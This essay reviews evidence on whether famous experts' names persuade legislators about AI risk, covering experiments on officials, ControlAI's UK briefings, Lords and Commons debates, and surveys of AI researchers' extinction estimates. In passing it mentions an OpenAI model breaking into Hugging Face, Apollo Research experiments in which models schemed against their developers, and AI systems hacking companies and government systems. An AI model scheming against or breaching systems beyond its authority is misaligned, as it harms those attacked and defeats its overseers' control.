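Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, measured officials' opinions, which are better evidence of a change of mind than clicks are. Lee asked 690 state and local officials and legislative staff in the United States what they thought about three policies: needle exchanges, which give drug users clean needles; bans on genetically modified food; and rent control. Some of them first read one sentence about each policy, saying that experts from several universities had examined the issue and concluded, for example, that needle exchanges do not increase drug use.

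The sentence named no expert, cited no study and gave no data, so officials who changed their minds were largely deferring. Officials who read it were closer to the experts' position than those who didn't, by 0.08 on genetically modified food and 0.09 on rent control, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each difference is about half a step on a seven-point scale. On needle exchanges the difference was 0.04, which could easily have been chance. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was much larger, at 0.29 on both needle exchanges and rent control. That is about seven times the sentence's effect on needle exchanges and three times its effect on rent control.

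Lee also asked officials to guess what share of the relevant experts accepted each finding. Those who had read the sentence guessed higher on all three. This is weak evidence that they believed the findings, because they had just read what the experts concluded. Likewise, a senator can know that many AI scientists fear extinction without sharing that fear.

Lee's main result is that officials moved towards the evidence whether or not it suited their party, but his appendix makes that look less certain. When he simply counted how many officials opposed rent control, the economists' conclusion raised the share from 13% to 18% among Democrats and from 49% to 70% among Republicans. Lee takes figures like these as a sign that officials want to be right but also want their existing views confirmed. If the same holds for AI, expert warnings will be most persuasive to legislators who already wanted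 to regulate technology companies.

Economists sometimes cite a replication of this study, *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, in which Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024) ran Lee's code on Lee's data and got nearly identical results. This rules out most mistakes in the calculations, but the replication involved no new officials, so it doesn't show whether a different 690 officials would respond in the same way.

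Other evidence points the other way. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Martin Baekgaard and colleagues asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret evidence for themselves. The politicians tended to misread it when it contradicted their existing views, and giving them more evidence made the bias worse. The two results may be compatible, because a politician who has to interpret figures has much more room for misreading than one who reads "experts concluded". That would favour deference, provided the experts are right.

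### Strong and weak evidence

Officials who defer to experts might accept anything that sounds scientific. Daniel Bergan and three colleagues tested this on 232 elected local officials in the United States, as they explain in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* Each official read about two of four policies: cash assistance, rent control, stand-your-ground laws and a policing strategy called focused deterrence. For each policy, the researchers randomly showed the official either strong evidence, from several large studies, or weak evidence, from one small study or an anecdote.

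Strong evidence raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, roughly twice the shift that Lee found. Weak evidence barely changed support. Ideology had mixed effects on how officials rated the evidence. For instance, conservatives were more likely than others to find weak evidence on rent control convincing, but were less persuaded by strong evidence on cash assistance.

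The researchers recruited officials for an online survey from a database of more than 15,000, and those who volunteered may have been unusually interested in evidence. The experiment also doesn't fully separate the quality of the evidence from the prestige of its source. On cash assistance, the strong version cited scholarly reviews and the weak version cited a local news story about one programme in Birmingham, Alabama. An official who knew nothing about sample sizes could have preferred the strong version simply because it cited scholars.

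Both experiments covered rent control, and officials' views moved in opposite directions. In Lee's experiment, officials read that rent control does not increase the supply of affordable housing, and became less favourable to it. In Bergan's, officials read strong research in favour of rent control, and their support rose by more than a point. Both messages could be accurate, since a policy can help existing tenants without adding to the supply of affordable housing. But whoever chose the research determined which way the officials' views moved. A senator who hears only from Hinton and Tegmark, or only from LeCun, is in much the same position as those officials.

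### The same invitation from a scientist or a councillor

To measure the effect of a source cue, researchers have to keep the message the same and change the speaker. In *What Drives Politicians to Act on Climate?*, Pereira, Perez and colleagues did this with invitations to a real webinar that Oxford Net Zero, a University of Oxford programme, held for local politicians in April 2021. They invited 21,932 officials in the United States, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Italy, Germany and France. The first two sentences told the 5,298 who opened their invitation that it came from either a climate scientist (a professor who had helped write a report for the UN's climate panel) or a British city councillor.

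European officials were 2.3 percentage points more likely to click on a link when the message came from a scientist rather than a fellow politician, the opposite of what the researchers expected. American officials were 4.2 points less likely to click when the scientist wrote, but chance alone would often produce a gap that large (p = 0.17), so the experiment does not establish that scientists put American officials off. Among Republicans elected on party ballots, the drop was 14.7 points, which chance would produce less often (p = 0.04). But the researchers describe that comparison as exploratory, and comparing enough subgroups will eventually produce a striking result by chance. They suspect that American politics has damaged climate scientists' credibility, though they acknowledge that some Americans may have disliked hearing from a European expert.

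Even the European result has a simpler possible explanation than trust in science. Some officials may only have wanted to find out who the professor inviting them was. Every invitation linked to the sender's personal website, and the researchers counted a click on any link as interest.

Five days after the webinar, all the officials received a second email with a link to join a UN-backed campaign for cutting emissions. The scientist's name on the original invitation made no detectable difference to how many officials clicked the link. Pereira and colleagues had also hoped to count pledges, but the organisation running the campaign did not provide the dates they needed. The expert's name therefore drew slightly more attention for a day or two but had no measurable effect on officials' willingness to act. A single cold email is a weak treatment, and a private hour with Hinton could have a much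 larger effect.

### When officials changed policy

Research did change municipal policy in Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Jonas Hjort and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments involving 2,150 municipalities. In one, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations. They valued large studies more than small ones and changed their beliefs after learning the findings. In the other, the researchers told some mayors about studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters as a result.

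This experiment has the most convincing outcome of the group because the researchers measured policy rather than opinion. But the policy was very easy to adopt. Reminder letters are cheap and bring in money, and a mayor can usually order them without winning a vote. The mayors could also consider results from other governments that had tried them. A legislator who hears that superintelligence could kill everyone has no trial to look at, and the proposed remedies are expensive and need the agreement of hundreds of colleagues.

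In an experiment in an American state legislature, Adam Zelizer randomly selected bills for discussion in a caucus with members from both parties. Lee-Whiting, Krashinsky and Roelofs (2023) reanalysed his data and confirmed that discussion won a bill more co-sponsors in both parties but did not make it more likely to pass. Co-sponsoring a bill is easy for a legislator, and endorsing an AI warning may be too, so the number of endorsements that advocates report may be a poor guide to how many politicians will act.

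Legislators also take cues from each other. Pereira and colleagues cite other field experiments by Zelizer in which these cues influenced legislators as much as direct information about a policy did. Hinton's influence may therefore come mostly through the few members he convinces in person, if their colleagues then follow them. An experiment that only compares members who heard from Hinton with members who didn't would miss this indirect influence. It could also underestimate his influence, because members of the second group would hear about him from colleagues.

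### Experiments on voters

Researchers can recruit voters far more easily than legislators, and the two often respond alike. Joshua Kertzer gathered experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) reports that the effects differed significantly in only 19 of his 162 comparisons. Results from voters are therefore a reasonable first guess about politicians, but only a first guess, because studies of politicians are often too small to detect a real difference.

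The clearest test of whether the messenger matters in communication about AI concerns its environmental impact. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans a short text about either the energy AI can save or the energy it uses, from either a scientist or a news outlet. A control group read neither. Everyone then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100. The text about energy use lowered ratings by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a news outlet. The text about energy savings raised them by about 20 points in both cases. Across all the outcomes measured, including support for regulation, the messenger significantly affected only people's interest in buying an AI-enabled fridge.

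Brodeur and colleagues compared a message from a scientist with a journalist's report of scientists' findings, so every reader knew that the claim came from scientists. They did not compare a scientist with a politician or a company head, and they used no famous names. The result therefore leaves open whether names matter. Readers also probably felt able to judge a claim about electricity use for themselves, which is harder with a claim about superintelligence. Under the theory of deference, names should matter most when people cannot assess the content.

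*How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) used a similar design, varying both what Americans read about AI and who said it. The messages covered racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models, but not extinction or loss of control. The abstract contains no results.

The political consultancy Engagious gathered some evidence on whether famous names persuade people by testing messages on small groups of conservatives and liberals in the summer of 2026. The first script, described in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round in August, the consultants replaced the three names with an account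 of how OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face. Both groups then took the danger much more seriously, and many participants were horrified.

This was not a randomised experiment. Different people took part in each round, and the consultants also changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. So nobody can say how much of the improvement came from dropping the names. Still, the result fits Bergan's finding that officials respond more to a documented event or a solid body of research than to an assertion. It also suggests that Sanders was wise to open his August letter with incidents. Participants in the first round backed all six proposed rules, including incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they believed Musk or feared catastrophe.

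Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, tested the effect of words alone by showing American voters anonymous quotations about AI. Pope Leo XIV's call for the builders of AI to cultivate moral discernment won 60% agreement, Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man 44%, Altman's hopes for scientific progress 38%, and the investor Marc Andreessen's praise of AI as perhaps civilisation's best creation 32%. Showing the same quotations with names attached to a second random group would have measured how much each name raises or lowers agreement, but Toscano and Stone had no reason to do this because they wanted unbiased reactions to the words.

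Experts can also sway the public in AI's favour. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* reports two experiments in which people read that scientists agreed about AI's benefits. The messages made readers more aware of the agreement, which made them more hopeful and therefore more supportive of AI research. Scientists do not agree about the risk of extinction from AI, so nobody could honestly send a similar message about it, whether to warn or to reassure.

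Other studies of AI warnings cannot isolate the effect of who is speaking. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people at Harvard before and after a talk by Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly severe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The audience had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and Soares helped to write the study. Even if the talk did persuade the newcomers, the cause could have been his arguments, his manner or his job title. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract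 from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports a proper experiment, but it tested how extinction warnings affect people's concern about present harms, not whether it matters who gives the warnings.

### Separating the name from the evidence

The table shows which studies changed the evidence, which changed the speaker, and how close each came to measuring a political decision.

| Study | Participants | Did the evidence change? | Did the speaker change? | Outcome closest to a decision |
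|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | State legislative offices | Yes: facts, a story or neither | No | Attending a webinar |
| Lee | State and local officials | Yes: experts' conclusion or nothing | No | Stated support for a policy |
| Bergan and colleagues | Local officials | Yes: strong or weak | Partly, along with the evidence | Stated support for a policy |
| Pereira and colleagues | Local officials in six countries | Only the supporting arguments | Yes: scientist or councillor | Clicking on a link to a pledge |
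| Hjort and colleagues | Brazilian mayors | Yes: research or nothing | No | A new local policy |
| Brodeur and colleagues | American public | Yes: favourable or unfavourable | Yes: scientist or journalist | Stated support for regulation |

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested how legislators respond to an AI warning when the name attached to it is chosen at random. *How new issues become polarized* surveyed 129 state legislators in 2021–22 about their views on AI policy, and the campaign group ControlAI counts how many of the politicians it briefs go on to back its statement, but neither assigned some politicians to hear from famous experts and others not to. Claims about whether Hinton's name influences legislators therefore rest on anecdotes and on experiments about other subjects.

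Researchers could run the missing experiment, on how much an expert's name sways legislators, without deceiving anyone. Hinton, Altman and Amodei all signed the extinction statement, as did many researchers few politicians have heard of. Each group of legislators would receive an email that quotes the statement and either truthfully attributes it to one signatory or gives no name. Half of each group would also receive a short account of the Hugging Face breach, with a link to the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. If Hinton's name made the statement alone as persuasive as the account of the breach, legislators would be using his fame in place of evidence. If his name only made them more likely to read the investigation, they would be using it sensibly, to decide what deserves their time. Other groups should receive LeCun's reassurance, with and without his name, because legislators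 may defer more readily to an expert who tells them they don't need to act.

The experiment should also test whether legislators notice when experts speak outside their field. In their letter on SB 1047, Hinton and the law professor Lawrence Lessig argued for a legal duty to develop AI carefully. Researchers could attribute that argument to Hinton in some emails and to Lessig in others. If legislators found it more convincing from Hinton, they would be trusting him about law because of his work on neural networks.

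In addition to measuring clicks, the researchers would need to ask legislators how likely they thought a catastrophe was, and then track their votes, co-sponsorships and requests for briefings over several months.

The hardest part would be finding enough legislators. Lee's contact list had 7,363 state legislators, and about a quarter of the American officials in the climate experiment opened their invitation. At that rate, about 1,860 legislators would open an AI email. If the researchers split them into two groups and 12% of one group clicked, a name would have to change that rate by about 4.5 percentage points for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting its effect. That is nearly twice the effect of the scientist's name in Europe. To learn whether a name matters more when the evidence is weak, they might need four times as many readers. The US Congress, with 535 voting members,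 is far too small. The researchers could include legislative staff (Lee's list had another 9,432) or recruit legislators in several countries. They would also have to give close colleagues the same version, as Pereira and colleagues did with councils, so that members who heard from Hinton did not pass his warning on to those who were supposed to hear from nobody.

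## What surveys and briefing records show about legislators

Until researchers test whether Hinton's name sways legislators, the closest evidence is surveys of legislators and notes from people who brief them. Neither can prove that a famous name changed anyone's mind, but both concern AI, unlike most of the experiments on officials.

### Whom state legislators want to hear from

In December 2021 Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff sent a questionnaire about AI to 7,355 US state legislators, to follow up on the Schiffs' email experiment. They report in *How new issues become polarized* that 129 offices in 44 states responded, a rate of about 2%. Respondents ranked seven sources of advice by how important it was to listen to them: academics and think tanks, private companies, the public, advocacy groups, the federal government, international bodies and the media.

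The parties disagreed most about companies, which Republicans ranked one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. Republicans also gave more weight to the public, while Democrats gave more to international bodies. On AI policy in general, academics came second on average among Democrats and third among Republicans. Both parties ranked academics second on ethical and social questions and third on security and economic competition.

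Academics did well with both parties, but respondents may have been unusually fond of them. An office that answers a questionnaire from university researchers probably thinks better of academics than the 98% that ignored it. Only about 43 Democrats took part, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference between the parties. Respondents also had to rank the sources against each other, so Republicans' lower general ranking of academics may only reflect a higher regard for companies.

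The seven categories also fit AI warnings badly. Hinton, an emeritus professor, and Amodei, who runs a private company, both signed the extinction statement. A Democrat who trusts academics and a Republican who trusts companies each have a reason to believe it, which may be part of its appeal to politicians. The questionnaire did not cover extinction or loss of control, so nobody knows whether these legislators would have trusted the same people on those subjects.

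Many legislators were already worried about AI before the famous warnings. In the winter of 2021–22, 73% of those surveyed thought its social and ethical risks were a major concern that innovators should take more seriously, and 65% thought it better to start regulating immediately than to wait. The parties differed little on either point.

### Two Colorado bills

Legislators may act differently when a bill comes up than their answers to researchers suggest, so Jacobson and the Schiffs also studied how four AI laws passed, including two in Colorado that had very different witnesses.

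| | Insurance bill, 2021 | Facial recognition bill, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Users of the AI | Private insurers | Police and public schools |
| Main worry | Discrimination, especially by race | Discrimination, among several others |
| Main requirement | Insurers test their own systems and report the results | A pause on new purchases, with interim rules |
| Academic witnesses | None | Six, all in favour |
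| Critics who testified | Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce, two insurance agents | A security industry association and Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition |
| Vote | On party lines | Democrats and some Republicans |

The researchers think the academics may help explain why the second bill divided Republicans instead of uniting them against it. Some of the most vocal opponents of the insurance bill voted for this one. The academics were good witnesses because they testified about whether facial recognition works and whether it is biased, which researchers can test on existing systems, and because none of the six disagreed with the bill. A legislator who hears Hinton and LeCun on extinction gets conflicting views on a question that researchers can't test in the same way.

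But the table contains several other explanations, and comparing two bills that differ in so many ways can't show which difference mattered. Republicans who dislike rules for business may see rules for the police and schools as limits on government. Insurers are experienced lobbyists, while Clearview AI had existed only since 2017. The insurers opposed their bill together, but users of facial recognition were split, and the state's association of police chiefs wanted a pause on buying more of it. The insurance debate also centered on racial discrimination, on which the parties already had fixed positions. Academics may even have come because the second bill looked likely to succeed.

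The other two laws leave it unclear whether academics' testimony helps a bill win support from both parties. In 2019 Illinois legislators from both parties backed a law requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI assesses their video interviews. Outside groups took little interest in it, so a bill can win support from both parties without a group of professors testifying. In Idaho the same year, a computer science professor was central to the debate on software that predicts whether defendants are safe to release before trial, and the legislature voted unanimously to open such software to public inspection. But the trade association for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, had helped draft the bill, and the bill's sponsor had dropped a requirement that the software be free of bias. All four bills passed, so the study includes no case in which academics testified for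 a bill that failed.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, which halved the gap between the parties. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

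The experts' warnings may have contributed to the change, since the second survey ran in May and June 2023, soon after the call for a six-month halt and around the time of the extinction statement. ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have contributed too, since both had come out after the first survey and officials could try ChatGPT for themselves. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the influences of that year.

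Only 30% of the officials surveyed felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 52% did not. Officials who feel uninformed have to rely on somebody, but these figures don't show whose advice they will take.

### How a campaigner borrows the experts' authority

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, began briefing British lawmakers in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez (2025), one of its policy advisers, describes her method in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She wrote to lawmakers she had never met, followed up persistently and offered a 45-minute briefing. She estimates that 80 to 85% of those she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. Few had an aide with time to study it.

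García Martínez advises against opening with the claim that AI could cause human extinction. A lawmaker would immediately ask how, and she writes that she lacks the authority to make that case convincingly. Instead, she begins by quoting the extinction statement and hands over the list of signatories. She explains who Hinton and Bengio are, points out Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, and lets the lawmaker read on. Some are surprised to see Bill Gates on the list.

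If the lawmaker looks uncomfortable, she says she felt the same when she first saw the list and wondered what was worrying these people. She then explains that developers train AI systems on data instead of programming them line by line, so they do not fully understand how the systems work. She quotes Amodei's guess that people understand "maybe" 3% of it. She describes experiments by Apollo Research, a safety lab, in which AI models schemed against their developers. She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe before the public uses them. Finally, she asks the lawmaker to support ControlAI's statement in public.

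Used in this way, the experts' names mainly get lawmakers to listen to the arguments that follow. This deference is sensible because a lawmaker with dozens of other subjects to consider needs some way to decide which deserve 45 minutes. García Martínez wants lawmakers to be able to explain their support in their own words, so she recommends short points that they can repeat to constituents and colleagues. But the names are easier to remember than the arguments, and a lawmaker who forgets the experiments can still repeat that Nobel laureates are worried.

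Some lawmakers object that technology executives exaggerate AI's power in order to attract investment. García Martínez calls this a fair concern but answers that scientists such as Bengio and Hinton have also warned about AI risk, and that Hinton left Google to speak about it. García Martínez adds that current and former employees have done so too, some at the risk of losing shares worth millions of dollars.

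Her answer weakens the charge that the whole warning is marketing, though a sincere warning can still be wrong. The executives' signatures help to impress the lawmaker at the start of the meeting, but once the lawmaker doubts the executives, the briefer's case depends on other people. Her published talking points also include no expert who disagrees, such as LeCun, so a lawmaker who hears only this briefing could reasonably conclude that scientists are far more united than they are.

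ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which lawmakers endorse, has the same structure as the briefing. It opens with the fact that "Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists, and CEOs of leading AI companies" have called the risk of extinction a global priority. That is true whether or not the danger is real, so a lawmaker can accept it without taking a view on extinction. But lawmakers who sign also assert that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and they ask the government to introduce the binding rules it has promised for the most powerful systems. The people who signed the extinction statement did not endorse either point by signing it.

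ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, goes further than its sources in its headline, "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". The experts wrote that reducing the risk should be a priority alongside nuclear war, which is a claim about what governments should work on. They did not estimate that the two risks were equally large.

### One in three, then one in two

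Staffers and MPs had told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but by May 2025 about one in three of the first 70 or so lawmakers it briefed had signed. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez) reports 140 first briefings by February 2026, 14 of them with staff only, and more than 100 supporters. ControlAI's summary of its own results (Andrea, 2026) puts the success rate at about one in two.

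An assessment that lgonza co-wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum gives the most detailed count. By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and of the politicians it met who did not already support the statement, about 48.5% signed afterwards. This rate excludes people who signed without a meeting. If all 160 meetings were with people who had yet to sign, about 78 signed afterwards, and the other 47 or so signed without a briefing.

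Hinton's and Bengio's signatures cannot by themselves explain the rise in the success rate, because both were on the list in 2024 and still on it in 2026. If ControlAI counted both rates the same way, about 60% of the later meetings must have succeeded. Some of the increase may have come from lawmakers who heard an early briefing and took months to decide. García Martínez attributes much of it to other lawmakers. She says that after 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing her to colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted. She also mentions emails from constituents, the spread of deepfakes and the visible pace of AI. lgonza estimates that the emails alone brought in only five to ten supporters.

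Her account fits Adam Zelizer's finding that legislators take cues from each other. A famous scientist may have the most influence on the first few legislators to sign, who have few or no colleagues to follow.

All these figures come from ControlAI or from people close to it. lgonza and the co-author belong to the Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and was founded by some of its staff. They declared the conflict of interest and let ControlAI comment on a draft. Their conclusion that donors should give the campaign more money still deserves the same caution as a company's praise for its own product.

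Their estimate that ControlAI has signed up 8.9% of all parliamentarians is too high. The 125 signatories are 8.9% of about 1,400, which is roughly the membership of Westminster alone, but a quarter of them sit elsewhere. The 93 at Westminster are between 6% and 7% of its members.

They also compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months, while ControlAI had about 46 MPs and a similar number of peers after 16 months. The EU campaign had a far more familiar cause and well-connected leaders, so ControlAI's record is impressive for a team of about three advisers. But the comparison only measures how fast campaigns recruited people, not whether they joined because of Nobel laureates, good arguments or persistence.

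The lawmakers also selected themselves. Those who accept a stranger's invitation to discuss the dangers of AI are probably more worried than those who ignore it, and nobody has published how many ignored it. Lord Fairfax, an extreme case, told the Lords that he had first spoken on the subject in his twenties and had done so again two years earlier, before ControlAI began briefing Parliament. His name on the list is therefore not evidence that the campaign persuaded him.

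Above all, no comparison group of lawmakers heard the same briefing without the names. ControlAI could create one with little extra effort, because García Martínez already varies about a fifth of her pitch to see what works. She could choose at random whether to open a meeting with the list of signatories or with Apollo's experiments. With 80 meetings of each kind, she would probably detect a difference in the share of lawmakers who signed only if it were about 22 percentage points or more, but an effect that large is plausible if the names matter as much as she thinks.

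### What the signatories did in Parliament

Lawmakers' speeches are better evidence of how seriously they took the statement than their signatures, which take little effort. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax opened a House of Lords debate on keeping advanced AI under control. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes the official record, he thanked ControlAI for help in preparing his speech and repeated the opening of its statement almost word for word. Lord Goldsmith listed Altman and Hinton among the signatories and quoted Amodei's 3% figure. Baroness Foster said that developers grow AI systems instead of building them. All three were on ControlAI's list of supporters by May. Such phrases were common by then, so Goldsmith and Foster may not have taken them from ControlAI's briefings.

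Baroness Cass, a paediatrician who also appears on the list, deferred more openly than anyone else. "If the AI executives are worried, I am worried," she told the committee. She had just quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who argued that companies should not make all the decisions about AI themselves. His argument about who should decide is a reason to regulate, but it does not show how great the danger is.

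Some details changed as speakers repeated them. Fairfax told peers that Amodei had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction. Baroness Bennett, who is not on the list, was just as vague and named no one when she cited "many experts" who think there is a great deal of hype about human-level AI.

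Three weeks later Lord Hunt, another supporter, thanked ControlAI and asked the government to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. According to the record on Parallel Parliament (2026), he cited Amodei's latest warning and Hassabis's statement that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined in. Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor who is not on the list, unlike most speakers described the disagreement among experts, with Hinton at one end, LeCun at the other, and Amodei and Hassabis in between. After talking to colleagues at two British AI institutes, he had concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable, and he wanted a commission to consult all four men. He gave the fairest description of the technical dispute in the debate, but his view on enforcement deserves less deference because enforceability depends partly on what governments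 would agree to inspect.

Groups other than ControlAI have also helped lawmakers with their speeches. Parallel Parliament (2025) records that the MP who opened an earlier debate on AI safety, in December 2025, thanked two people from the campaign group PauseAI.

The supporters' demands grew more specific during 2026. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. He had drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. On 8 September he introduced a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI had written that bill, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

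Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and seek an international agreement. The government refused to back the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills of this kind very rarely become law without government support, because Parliament gives them so little time (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

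Signing a letter for a ban is politically riskier than signing a statement for unspecified regulation, so the 70 names on the letter are better evidence of conviction than the 125 on the statement. The two groups only partly overlap, and some who signed the milder statement may never have wanted a ban. Baroness Berger, who leads the campaign among lawmakers, told Ahmed for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026) that success for her would include serious investment in Britain's own AI. Fairfax wants a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence. Both could sign the statement because it left such choices open. Ahmed gave its total as more than 125 at the end of July, so either recruitment had slowed since May or nobody had updated the figure.

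Ministers meet AI companies far more often than they meet ControlAI, and they have changed their language more than their policy. On the day of the letter, Goldsmith asked what the government was discussing with other countries about the dangers of superintelligence. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), acknowledged "serious risks" and described Britain's work with other governments on testing AI models. It did not commit to a treaty and reaffirmed that existing regulators would oversee most AI systems where people use them.

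On 19 November, Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP and another supporter, was due to lead the first debate in the main Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. The remarks he gave beforehand to Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, differed from the January speeches. He mentioned no Nobel laureate, and he began with AI systems that had hacked companies and breached government systems before citing an engineer who had recently left Anthropic and thought superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence within the decade.

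## How accurate AI experts' judgments have been

Lawmakers who sign ControlAI's statement are trusting expert judgments that they could partly check. Researchers have asked thousands of AI scientists how likely a catastrophe is, and the scientists' answers show how widely the field shares Hinton's and Amodei's views. Some forecasts that experts made in 2022 and 2023 can also now be compared with what happened.

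### What AI researchers believe as a group

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known survey of AI researchers. In October 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before, and offered them $50 to take part. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports their answers. Each respondent estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", answering one of three randomly assigned wordings of the question.

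| Wording | People asked | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% is two to four times the usual median among AI researchers but close to the mean, which a minority of very high answers pulls up. He is more worried than the typical researcher but not an outlier, since 41% to 51% of researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave at least 10%. Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" is more unusual. On the most similar question, about extremely bad outcomes from AI that outperforms people at every task, one in ten researchers gave 25% or more.

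A politician can find an expert to support almost any estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. LeCun has put it below 1%. The median estimate of a large group is a better guide to expert opinion than any of these figures, but it also has problems.

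The table shows an inconsistency. AI destroying humanity because people lost control of it cannot be more probable than AI destroying humanity at all. Yet the researchers asked about loss of control gave a median probability twice as high as those asked about AI destroying humanity by any route. Different people answered the two questions, but with groups this large, chance alone would rarely produce such a gap between their means. Mentioning a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine, and so made it seem more likely.

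Wording had a bigger effect on the dates researchers predicted. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every job only by 2116, although a job is little more than a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Those who first saw the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X" gave estimates almost a million times lower than those who answered in percentages.

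In *FAQ*, a later defence of the survey, Grace doubts that this explains the 5%, because a researcher who thought the risk was one in a million and felt obliged to write a whole number would surely write 0 or 1. That is a good argument about the many who gave 10% or more, but we can't tell from it how they would have replied after reading about lightning.

Critics also doubt that the respondents were typical. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell, who ignored her invitation, suspects that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to be heard. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out "a careful risk analysis". Grace has a strong reply to Mitchell but a weaker one to Dietterich. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any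 question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. Researchers who had hardly thought about superhuman AI before also gave a median of 5%. This suggests that worried volunteers did not create the result, but it also means many answers came from people who had barely considered the subject.

A larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), seems at first to contradict hers. It drew on replies from 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Asked what one thing most worried them about AI, only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 9% misinformation, and 4% alignment and control. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who opened the survey, but the replies analysed came from about 4% of those invited.

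Both results can be true, just as a homeowner may think there is a 5% chance of a serious flood and still worry most about the mortgage. A senator who says "only 3% of AI researchers worry about extinction" is misreporting the survey, because the question asked about their greatest worry. An advocate who says "AI researchers expect a catastrophe" is also misreporting it, since the median estimate of its probability was 5%.

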